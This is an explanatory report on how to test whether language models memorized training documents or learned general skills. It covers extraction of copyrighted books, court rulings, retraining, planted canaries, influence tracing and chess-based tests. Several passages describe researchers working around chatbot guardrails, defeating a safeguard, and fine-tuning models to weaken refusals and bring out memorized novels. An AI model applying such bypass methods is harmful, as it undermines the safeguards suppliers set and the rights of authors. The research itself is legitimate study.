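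The costs affect whether extraction can replace buying the book. Few people would pay $119.97 for a slightly flawed copy of a paperback. Extracting three-quarters of the novel for $2.44 costs less than buying it in a shop, but the reader would have to accept the gaps, write some software and work around the guardrail. The researchers gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing in January 2026, and found that the procedure still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. The providers may have closed these routes since.

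### Fine-tuning on one novelist's books

Refusals come from training that a supplier adds after the model has learned from its main collection of text. Several suppliers let customers fine-tune their models, and this can weaken the refusals. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, wanted to know whether it would also bring out memorized books. (This is a different Liu from the one whose 2025 experiments on completing unseen text appear in the previous section.)

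Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose in an author's style, a capability that a company making writing software might reasonably want. In one experiment, the training examples came only from Haruki Murakami's novels. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from books by 32 other authors and compared the output with the originals. Because none of those books was in the fine-tuning data, any memorized text must have come from the models' earlier training.

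Fine-tuning brought out long passages, the longest more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had produced no verbatim run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning on Murakami's novels, verbatim runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels brought out about as much text as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories brought out far less.

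Fine-tuning also helped to show where the text came from. The researchers searched two very large collections of web text for the passages over 150 words. About 13% were missing from both, even ignoring small differences in case and punctuation, but 80 of the 81 books were in pirated book collections. This is circumstantial evidence that some suppliers trained on whole books and not just on quotations.

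The study's headline figure is much weaker. Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but they measured this with bmc@5, which Cooper and colleagues criticized in their paper on matched controls for relying on short matches. Cooper (2026) sets out this criticism of the study at length in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, and explains that prospective plaintiffs had been asking about the study because they wanted to cite it in court.

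To calculate bmc@5, the researchers generate 100 outputs for every excerpt of a book and mark each run of five or more consecutive words found anywhere in the book. They drop runs that share five consecutive words with the prompt and pool the rest. Cooper objects that the summaries still leak the answer after this trimming. A summary that mentions two brothers, a storm and a lighthouse gives a capable model most of what it needs to write "the brothers reached the lighthouse", and the measure would count those five words as memorized if they were in the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output had matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words.

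One of the study's experiments shows why the lack of a matched control matters. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* roughly tripled after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest verbatim run was 18 words both times.

In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues supply some of what was missing. They compared the models' outputs for one book with an unrelated book and still got an average coverage of 11.1%, against 48.5% in the Murakami experiments. This is a useful baseline, but it doesn't test for leakage, because the prompts hadn't summarized the book used for comparison. They also found that the overlap between summary and excerpt hardly predicted the length of the longest match. That doesn't address Cooper's objection, since Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and doubts only the many short ones.

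The same version breaks the coverage down by length. In the Murakami experiments, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, long runs made up about 3% of the typical book. An expert could defend that figure, along with the much higher ones for *Coraline* and a few other very popular titles.

The study is even weaker evidence that copies reach the market, because the pooled fragments are out of order and nobody could reassemble them without owning the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost more than $11,000. But a verbatim run of several hundred words is hard to explain unless the text is in the weights. The researchers got a similar result from Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer released versions from before and after chatbot training. The earlier version produced unbroken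 runs of up to 2,680 words. The chatbot suppressed most of the memorized text, and fine-tuning restored much of it. So if a supplier trained a chatbot on a company's files, the chatbot's refusals don't prove that the files left no trace.

### What courts have decided

Very few courts have seen evidence of this quality. Most rulings so far are about whether developers may copy works to train a model, and they depend on the evidence the parties chose to present.

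| Case | What the court decided | Evidence of memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | The model holds copies of song lyrics, and both these and its outputs can infringe | Lyrics that came out with simple prompts |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, English High Court, November 2025 | The image model is not an infringing copy | The judge found that the model does not store its training data |
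| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use | The authors did not complain of any copied output |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence presented | No substantial extraction |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Delaware, 2025 | Training was not fair use, mainly because Ross was building a substitute | The dispute was about the copies used in training |

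The parties in *Bartz* settled. The Munich decision was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026. Ross, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal research service, took its case to the Third Circuit, which ruled against it in the autumn of 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* in an October brief and tried to distinguish the Third Circuit's ruling, as defendants normally do with an unfavorable decision. Because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, the case matters more to arguments about substitution than to arguments about what a model remembers.

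Judge Stein had not decided the summary judgment motions in the OpenAI cases by 24 October 2026, but he had already made two rulings about outputs. In the news cases, he held that a summary isn't substantially similar to an article if the two share only facts and ideas, which nobody owns. In the authors' cases, OpenAI argued that the same was true of ChatGPT's summaries of novels, but he allowed the claims about outputs to go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) quotes his finding that the complaint "squarely alleges" that ChatGPT based the summaries on the authors' books. Copyright can protect a novel's plot, unlike the facts in a news article.

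In their October brief, the publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had no need to copy the news because the defendants' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalize without it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If the court accepts this, it would weaken the common defence that a developer copied particular works only to teach general skills. But the argument could also hurt the publishers, because if the articles made little difference to the model's skill, they may also have contributed little of its value.

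The newer experiments are important because they offer a kind of evidence missing from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where both judges noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce their books. An author who now brought a case with a properly controlled extraction, of the kind that recovered most of *Harry Potter*, would raise a question those judges didn't have to decide. Jane Ginsburg, a Columbia law professor who co-wrote the fine-tuning study, and her colleagues argue that a developer's failure to prevent such extraction could weigh against fair use. They rely partly on the Google Books decision, in which the court found Google's security impressive and the authors' fears hypothetical. That reasoning would be much less helpful to a developer whose model can be made to reproduce a book for a few dollars.

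### Whether the model is itself a copy

The most far-reaching question is whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it, before anyone types a prompt. If it is, distributing the model may infringe each time, and where it was trained matters much less. Liu and colleagues point out that a British court can't hear a claim about copying done only in the United States, but could hear one about a model that contains copies and is available in Britain. A developer might then win on fair use in America and still lose elsewhere.

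American judges in *Kadrey* and in a case against Stability AI dismissed early claimants' theory that a model is a derivative work simply because a developer trained it on their material. Lemley and Cooper find that no American court has yet confronted the narrower claim that a model contains a copy of a specific work it memorized.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that such a model is a copy. Their definition of memorization covers reconstruction by any means, and they see no reason for it to matter that the copy is spread across billions of weights. A compressed file is also unreadable until a program unpacks it. Rijo notes that the U.S. Copyright Office drew on their work in a May 2025 report for the point that a sufficiently specific pattern is the memorized text.

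Lemley and Cooper, writing two years later, predict that courts will take a more practical view and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Cooper is an author of both papers, but the positions conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier paper is about what the word "copy" ought to cover and the later one is about how courts are likely to apply a statute that gives them little guidance. Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley used to represent Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

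Their test would partly reconcile the Munich and London rulings. In the Munich case, simple prompts got ChatGPT to output the song lyrics, so a court could treat them as stored in the model. In London, the judge found that Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained" and was therefore not a copy. Liu and colleagues think the London court might have decided otherwise if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies. If so, the two courts disagree partly because they had different facts.

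It is hard to say what "straightforward" means. Grok produced most of *Harry Potter* for $8.16 without refusing, which seems straightforward on almost any reading. Gemini's version was cheaper, but the researchers had to work around a guardrail to get it. Claude's cost about $120 and required them to defeat a safeguard. GPT-4.1 stopped after a chapter. Under the practical test, a court might say that Grok contained most of the book and GPT-4.1 at most a chapter, and have trouble deciding about Gemini and Claude. But a supplier can strengthen a refusal or an output filter without changing what the model learned from the book, so under this test the same weights could count as a copy before the change and not after it. The test works better for models whose weights the public can download, because users can run them without the supplier's filters.

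Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition avoids that oddity but has a different problem. If it covers reconstruction by techniques that nobody has invented, a developer can't be sure that its model is free of copies, and a claimant can always say that a better technique will find them. Matched controls reduce this problem because they can identify memorized passages that nobody could practically extract. They also show that the choice of definition matters a lot, because the Llama model in the previous section had memorized several times more of *The Da Vinci Code* than a tester could realistically extract.

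Trade secret law doesn't use the concept of a copy, so the insurer can largely ignore this debate. An expert for either kind of claimant should still record the number of attempts, their cost, the settings, and whether anyone had to bypass a safeguard or alter the model. If Lemley and Cooper are right, those details may decide a copyright case.

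## Testing whether an answer depended on particular training documents

Matched controls and extraction both require a passage with fixed wording, and the insurer's early-settlement rule has no fixed wording. A model that learned the rule could state it in new words, or follow it when somebody describes a claim. The insurer's expert needs to know whether the model would have given the same advice if it had been trained without the insurer's files.

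The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on particular documents is to retrain the model without them. Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have developed substitutes that are less certain but cheaper or more accessible. The table lists the methods roughly from strongest and most expensive to weakest and cheapest.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
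| Train again without the documents | Training data, training software and a lot of computing | Whether the answer depends on them |
| Compare saved versions from before and after the documents came in | The saved versions and the order of the training data | The average effect of a group of documents |
| Plant made-up secrets in the files | The files before training, and preferably token probabilities afterwards | Whether training stores strings of that kind |
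| Estimate each document's influence on an answer | Weights, training data and a lot of computing | Which documents probably contributed |
| Count documents that link a question to its answer | Searchable training data and token probabilities | Whether answers follow what is common in the data |
| Compare an ending after its own opening and after unrelated ones | Token probabilities and a sample of the training data | Whether the ending is common everywhere |
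| Estimate the model's capacity | The number of weights | Roughly how much the model could hold |

Someone with access only to a public chatbot can run hardly any of these tests. The exception is testing for planted secrets, because anyone can ask the chatbot to complete them.

### Training again without the documents

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this comparison from earlier work on classifiers. The counterfactual memorization of a training item $x$ is the average score on $x$ of models trained with it, minus the average score of models trained without it:

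$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{trained with }x} M(x)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{trained without }x} M(x)$$

Here $M(x)$ measures how well a model does on $x$. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens.

Suppose the supplier's model correctly predicts 90% of the tokens in each of two insurer documents, a privacy notice and a memo on reserves. Models trained without the notice still predict 86% of its tokens, because hundreds of companies use nearly the same one. Models trained without the memo predict 25% of its tokens. The memorization score is the difference in accuracy, so it is 0.04 for the notice and 0.65 for the memo. Zhang and colleagues found the same scores in a collection of real news articles, with 0.04 for a formulaic notice about stock options and 0.65 for an American Jewish Congress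 announcement printed in capitals.

An ordinary extraction test doesn't measure the average score of models trained without the text. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that this amounts to assuming such models would score zero. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated passage but not for a short or simple one.

The method can also test whether models learned a rule from the files, because the score can measure something other than text prediction. An expert could invent 200 claims and score each model by how often its advice matches the insurer's rule. Models trained without the files might match it 60% of the time, because ordinary practice often leads to the same advice. If models trained with the files match it 95% of the time, the difference of 35 percentage points is the effect of the files, even if no answer contains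 a copied sentence.

Scoring individual documents this way requires many models. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million weights each. Each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, and the same 400 models could score every document in that collection. A model with 8 billion weights is about 70 times larger, and it is unlikely that anyone would train 400 models of that size for a lawsuit.

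An expert concerned with one client needs far fewer models, because the supplier can leave out all of that client's files together. Leaving them out together is also more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that documents with many near-copies tend to get low scores, since a model trained without one copy still learns from the others. If the settlement rule appears in 300 files, removing them one at a time would make every file look irrelevant. A low score can also mean that the models trained with the document failed to learn it, as happened with badly formatted text.

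Retraining is most realistic when the supplier used the files only for fine-tuning, since repeating that stage takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. The expert should still repeat it several times, because random choices during training make two models differ even when their data is identical. Lesci and colleagues note that an average over such repetitions describes what a training method tends to produce, and may not describe the particular model the supplier sold. An opposing expert could fairly raise this objection, but it would be weak if all five models trained with the files followed the rule and none of five trained without them did.

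### Comparing saved versions of a model

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Lesci and colleagues use these copies to estimate the missing average without training anything new. Their method is called difference-in-differences and comes from economics:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{trained}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{untrained}}$$

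Suppose a model correctly predicts 40% of the tokens in the insurer's files just before training on them and 52% some time later. Over the same period, its score on similar files that it never trains on rises from 41% to 48%. General improvement on insurance documents accounts for 7 of the 12 points, and training on the insurer's files accounts for the other 5.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, which could easily be false. If the supplier added several other insurers' files between the two checkpoints, and the expert used newspaper articles as the untrained group, the insurer's files would seem to have a large effect even if the model had never trained on them. The untrained group therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as matched controls.

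Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose developers released the training data and checkpoints. They followed about 14,000 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, scoring each by the probability the model gave the whole sequence. The smallest model showed no lasting memorization that they could measure. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, although much of this faded before the end of the first pass through the data. Memorization was strongest for sequences from the last part of that pass. So when a client's files entered training can matter as much as how many files there were.

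The pattern in a model with 410 million weights closely predicted that in one with 12 billion. This suggests that a supplier could retrain a small model with the same data and schedule when retraining the large one is too expensive. But the prediction was about averages over large groups of sequences, so it may not hold for a single document.

The difference-in-differences result is also an average over a group, so it could be evidence that the insurer's archive changed the model, but not that page 12 of the manual did. The method suits fine-tuning well because the supplier normally has the version from before fine-tuning, and the expert can score both versions on the 200 invented claims.

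### Planting secrets in advance

Someone who can add text to the training data before training can choose text that a model could not produce by skill. Researchers call such planted strings canaries. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They calculated the probability the model gave to that sentence and to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number.

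Their measure, exposure, depends on where the planted string ranks among all the candidates:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2$ of a billion is about 30. The planted number ranked first, and $\log_2 1$ is 0, so its exposure was about 30 − 0 = 30 bits, the maximum. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20 bits.

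Exposure is easy to defend in court because the tester chose the string at random. A random string that was never in the training data has a one-in-two chance of an exposure of at least 1, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of at least 10. The ranking works much like the conformal test, but the controls are perfectly matched because any of them could have been the planted string.

A high exposure means that an informed attacker could find the string by comparing candidates, but users will not necessarily see it. In the same experiment, the planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. However, the model's most probable first digit was 0, and the planted number began with 2, so greedy decoding would have produced the wrong first digit.

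Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google email feature trained on users' messages. They planted sequences of random words up to 10,000 times among billions of word sequences. Sequences planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, and the rarest showed no sign of memorization. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a planted sequence that appeared four times.

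In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied how a larger training collection dilutes the trace of planted text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, once with planted text and once without. They randomly assigned each book passage, biography or test question to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A password that appears once leaves a stronger trace when the training collection is smaller. In further models, the trace of planted text could fade if the text appeared only early in training, which agrees with what Lesci and colleagues found by a different method.

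A company can plant strings in its archive before a supplier receives it, such as invented claims with random nine-digit reference numbers. If the supplier's product later completes one of these numbers and the file was not in the prompt, that would be strong evidence that the supplier trained on the archive, because a lucky guess is very unlikely. This evidence would not show that the model had learned the settlement rule.

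A failure to recover the strings proves much less, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found in experiments at OpenAI, reported in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned models to predict the reply in each example, using the input only as context. Each planted example had a four-digit code in the reply, for which the maximum exposure is 13.29. The median exposure varied greatly with the set-up, even when the codes appeared equally often.

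| Comparison | Median exposure in the first case | In the second |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible in the input (64 appearances), or blanked out (16) | Below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| Eight appearances early in training, or late | 3.26 | 6.80 |
| Four appearances each, with no codes planted more often, or with some | 3.36 | 13.29 |

The first and third rows come from a model with 20 billion weights that learned to sort bank customers' questions, and the second from a smaller model that learned to rewrite emails. Early codes can also have higher exposure than late ones. When the banking model's training made smaller adjustments towards the end, as is common, early codes had a median exposure of 8.76 and late ones 1.32.

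The first row is the most important for a company whose staff correct a model's drafts. When the code was in the input, the model learned to copy it, and when the researchers substituted another code, it copied that one. When the input lacked the code, the model could predict the reply only by memorizing which code went with which customer. An insurer's corrected drafts are probably closer to the second case. The claim file does not state the settlement rule, but the corrected letter follows it, so a model can match the correction only by learning the rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues used arbitrary codes, so applying their result to settlement rules is an extrapolation, although a rule that holds across thousands of claims should be easier to learn than a random number. An auditor who plants codes in the claim files could measure low exposure and wrongly conclude that the corrections were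 safe.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers have to add planted strings to the data before training. Tracing methods start from an answer the model has already given and search for the training documents it depended on.

Influence functions estimate how much more or less probable an answer would be if one document had counted slightly more in training. For each document, the software calculates how training on it would change the weights, corrects for how sensitive the training objective is to each change, and checks whether the result would make the answer more probable. This requires no retraining, but ranking every training document for one answer would take about as much computing as the original training.

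In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether models reason by looking up answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million training documents. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation. For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

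| Model | Factual answers found | Mathematical answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | None |

The documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. Many of them explained how to calculate a slope or contained code to do it, and such documents were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions with the larger model. Answers to different factual questions were mostly influenced by different documents. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers, which is close to the sense of "skill" used in this report.

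There are two serious doubts about this conclusion. First, the sample was a small part of the training data, so the true sources of the mathematical answers could have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to intermediate steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these ranked low in influence. Second, Lesci and colleagues point out that influence functions assume, among other things, that training has fully converged, which is typically untrue of language models. However, Ruis and colleagues tested the method by removing the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

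*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some indirect support for the 2024 finding. Models that first trained on abstract, rule-based data learned better when they later trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics, so practice with procedures seems to carry over. But the abstract data was quite unlike the web pages about slopes, so the result does not directly test that finding.

For a secret method, an influence ranking is most useful for showing whose documents rank highest. Thousands of authors have explained how to calculate a slope, but if a model's advice to settle a claim early depends mostly on one insurer's documents, the rule probably came from that insurer, even though the model is applying a procedure. Ruis and colleagues tested only school mathematics, so an expert who used influence rankings this way would first need to show that they can identify the source of a rule planted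 in the training data as a test.

One kind of tracing takes less compute because it counts phrases instead of calculating changes in weights. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) built a table of task-grams, which are pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training document. If "capital of Australia" appeared in 10,000 documents and "Canberra" in 7,000 of those, the probability of "Canberra" given "capital of Australia" would be 0.7. Wang and colleagues say a model is memorizing when its own probabilities rise and fall with these counts.

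The study tested the Pythia models on four tasks. For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 and grew with model size. It was weaker for a broad test of academic knowledge, and not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems. In translation, the larger models also produced more phrase pairs that appeared nowhere in the training data. These results fit those of Ruis and colleagues, but the mathematics result is weak evidence about reasoning because the models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, too few to show much of a pattern.

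Wang and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for the trivia questions and the mathematics problems to resemble the training data either more or less closely. One Pythia model answered 17% of trivia questions with the familiar wording and 9% with the unfamiliar wording, while another showed hardly any difference. Someone testing a model for a fact should therefore try the vocabulary of the source documents as well as plain English.

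The correlation describes a whole task, so it cannot show where one answer came from. The underlying counts can help if the supplier allows a search of its training data. An expert could look for documents that mention both a lawyer hired within ten days and an immediate offer, and record who wrote them. If they all came from the insurer, the supplier would have trouble arguing that the rule was common knowledge. The search might miss documents that state the rule differently, so the expert should try several wordings.

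### Comparing an ending after different openings

If the supplier will provide token probabilities but will not retrain anything, an expert can still filter out text that is likely everywhere. "The murder was committed by" may lead a model to "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder, whether or not the model memorized a particular sentence. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of an ending $s$ after its true opening $p$ with its average probability after openings $q_1,\dots,q_c$ drawn at random from the training data:

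$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_i)}$$

The metric uses a ratio that compares an ending's probability after its own opening with its probability after 5,000 random openings. It counts a passage as memorized only if the ending is reasonably probable after its own opening and the ratio is above a threshold. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" had a ratio of only 3, because Jaworski is a well-known figure from Watergate. "Corsair Gold AX850", the model number of a computer part, had a ratio of 1,560.

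Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the ratio could replace retraining. They chose 50 passages from Wikipedia text and trained a model with 124 million weights without each passage in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, so it accounted for about half the variation in memorization. They call this a proof of concept, which seems right given the small sample and model.

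They then applied the metric to two families of public models, Llama and OPT. For the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would have classified as memorized failed the new test. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to politicians, celebrities or countries. Even in a set of 50-token endings that each appeared only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

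The metric can misclassify ordinary skill as memorization. After a list of the numbers from 1 to 50, a good model will continue with 51 and 52, but it would hardly ever write that after a random opening, so the ratio would be very large even though the model is only counting. The threshold offers limited protection because Tiwari and colleagues set it at the average ratio for easily predicted sequences, and they accept that it does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. An expert could get a known false-positive rate by calculating the same ratio for matched controls and using it as the score in the conformal test.

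The experiments tested the metric only on base models. Chatbots are trained further on conversations, so random web text may no longer be the right source of openings for them. The metric also needs fixed wording, so it could help with the insurer's table of reserves but not with the settlement rule.

### How much a model can hold

Suppliers sometimes argue that a model is too small to contain its training data. Morris and colleagues provide the best-known estimate of how much a model can memorize. They distinguish information about a particular dataset, which they call unintended memorization, from information about the process that produced the data, which they call generalization. They measure both in bits. If a passage takes 150 bits to encode with a reference model and 90 with the tested model, the tested model has memorized 60 bits of it. The reference model represents general skill,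 as the models trained without the document do in the counterfactual method.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* removed general skill by training small models on random sequences, where nothing in one sequence helped to predict another. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. The models memorized small collections completely. As the collections grew, the total memorized rose to about 3.6 bits per weight and then stopped rising. Storing each weight with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

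At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold

$$8\times10^9\times3.6=28.8\times10^9\ \text{bits}\approx 3.6\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

Morris and colleagues consider a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. If the model spread its capacity evenly across those tokens, it would hold less than 0.002 bits per token.

But a model does not spread its capacity evenly across its training data. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 600,000 bytes as plain text, or 4.8 million bits, which is one six-thousandth of the model's capacity. The model could store 100 novels word for word in less than 2% of its capacity and nothing specific from nearly everything else, and the average would still be below 0.002 bits per token. It would need even less space, because it only has to store what its general skill cannot predict. Uneven storage is consistent with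 the extraction of most of *Harry Potter* from commercial systems, since popular books appear many times in training data. A low average therefore does not show that a model cannot contain a particular book, because the amount stored from one book can be far above the average.

The figure is also approximate. The models trained on random sequences had at most 20 million weights, so applying the result to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating 400-fold. Morris and colleagues describe it as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store data. The figure is precise enough to refute a claim that a model has memorized all of its training data, but it gives no information about any single document.

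Their other results suggest that an ordinary document is hard to detect. They tried to identify training passages by checking which ones the model predicted unusually well, and scored the method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The method scored 0.97 on some small models, even though those models reproduced none of their training passages when prompted. The score fell as the training collection grew, and the trend implies a score of about 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model had nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. This kind of test would probably not find an insurer's manual that appeared once in a collection of that size. The prediction is for an average passage, though, and may not hold for a rule that recurs in hundreds of claim files.

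## Testing for skill with altered and new problems

To show general skill, a model has to do well on problems where recall can't help. Finding no memorized content is not evidence of general skill, because a model can pass every test for memorized content and still have learned from the disputed files.

### Taking recall away

| Design | Why recall should not help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Problems written after the training cutoff | The answer did not exist when training ended | New wording can hide an old problem |
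| Known problems with names, numbers or rules changed | The memorized answer no longer fits | The changed version may simply be harder |
| Problems at increasing distance from a training example | Scores should fall where recall runs out | Somebody has to decide what counts as distance |
| Tasks whose answers a computer can check | The tester can keep making new ones | Few kinds of work have such a check |

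Writing new problems is the simplest design, but a new question about compound interest is not very different from the thousands a model has already seen. The tester also has to turn off web search and determine the real training cutoff, which later fine-tuning may have moved. The test also needs many questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly and 70 of 100 new ones, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about twelve points. With 300 questions of each kind, the margin would be about seven points.

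Changing a known problem can show whether a model relied on memorized wording, a memorized answer or a memorized method. Suppose a textbook asks for the yearly premium on a house worth $200,000 at a rate of 0.3%. Changing the owner's name alters the familiar wording. Changing the house's value makes the memorized answer, $600, wrong. Changing the rule, for example by charging the rate only on the part above $50,000, makes the memorized method wrong too, and the answer for the original house becomes $450. A model that still answers $600 is probably relying on memory. But the new rule also adds a step, so some models would get the problem wrong even if they had never seen the textbook. The tester needs a comparison model that wasn't trained on the textbook to measure how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the added difficulty.

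When a computer can check the answers, a tester can make problems in bulk and grade them without dispute. *Chess Puzzles*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 100 program-generated positions that appear in no other source, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. Epoch AI keeps even the name of the game secret in its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) and publishes no prompts or transcripts. Secrecy prevents contamination, but an opposing expert could fairly reject a result that nobody can inspect, so both sides' experts would have to see the questions under a confidentiality order.

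A model can also succeed on unseen problems with only a very narrow ability. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a model with 25 million weights on 13.4 million chess positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired only with its best move. The model found a winning move in 84.6% of the positions in 300 checkmate puzzles that Tang had kept out of the puzzle data. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion weights and learned from games, commentary and chess websites, did so in 27.9% on its first try. Tang calls the small model's success pattern-matching. It is still a kind of skill, since the positions were new, but the model can only solve chess puzzles. An expert who tells a court that a model "solves unseen problems" should say how closely those problems resembled the ones it trained on.

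### Chess, from familiar positions to random ones

The best-known attempt to control for resemblance appeared in January 2026. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sorted positions by how familiar they were likely to be, which requires no access to anyone's training data. They made 500 of each kind:

- **Well-known positions**, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
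- **Unfamiliar but normal-looking positions**, which they reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side. They discarded any that were in the database.
- **Random positions**, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

They gave each model a position in standard notation, asked for the best move and measured how much the move cost:

$$\text{loss}=\min\big(\max(0,\;e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}}),\;1000\big)$$

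Here $e$ is Stockfish's evaluation of the position from the player's side, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as the full loss of 1,000. The table shows average losses, with Gemini and Claude at their lowest reasoning settings. Four of the GPT-5 figures follow from the averages and percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.

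| Model | Well-known | Unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

GPT-5 did better overall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but progress was slowest on positions where recall helped least. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% on well-known positions, 11% on unfamiliar ones and 6% on random ones. On random positions, none of the three GPT models beat a program that picks legal moves at random, even when the researchers ignored the models' illegal moves.

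Illegal moves also became more common as positions became less familiar. Gemini 3 Flash made them in 0.2% of well-known positions, 8.2% of unfamiliar ones and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, but the last figure is inflated because 200 of the 500 answers hit the researchers' output limit. Without those answers it was 54.3%. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence, and they are probably right, because the rules of chess are the same in every position and a player who knows them should be able to follow them in unfamiliar ones.

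The quality of the legal moves is weaker evidence because random positions may be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a specialist program that learned by playing itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss was about 4 in one class of position and 54 in another.

The paper's conclusion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization is more doubtful. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%, but the ratio of loss on random positions to loss on well-known ones rose from 16 to 25. The paper reads too much into this ratio, because the loss on well-known positions had fallen to only 12. Reasoning reduced the loss on random positions by about 547 points and the loss on well-known ones by only 40, since there was little left to gain there. Recall can't easily explain a 65% improvement on positions that nobody has played.

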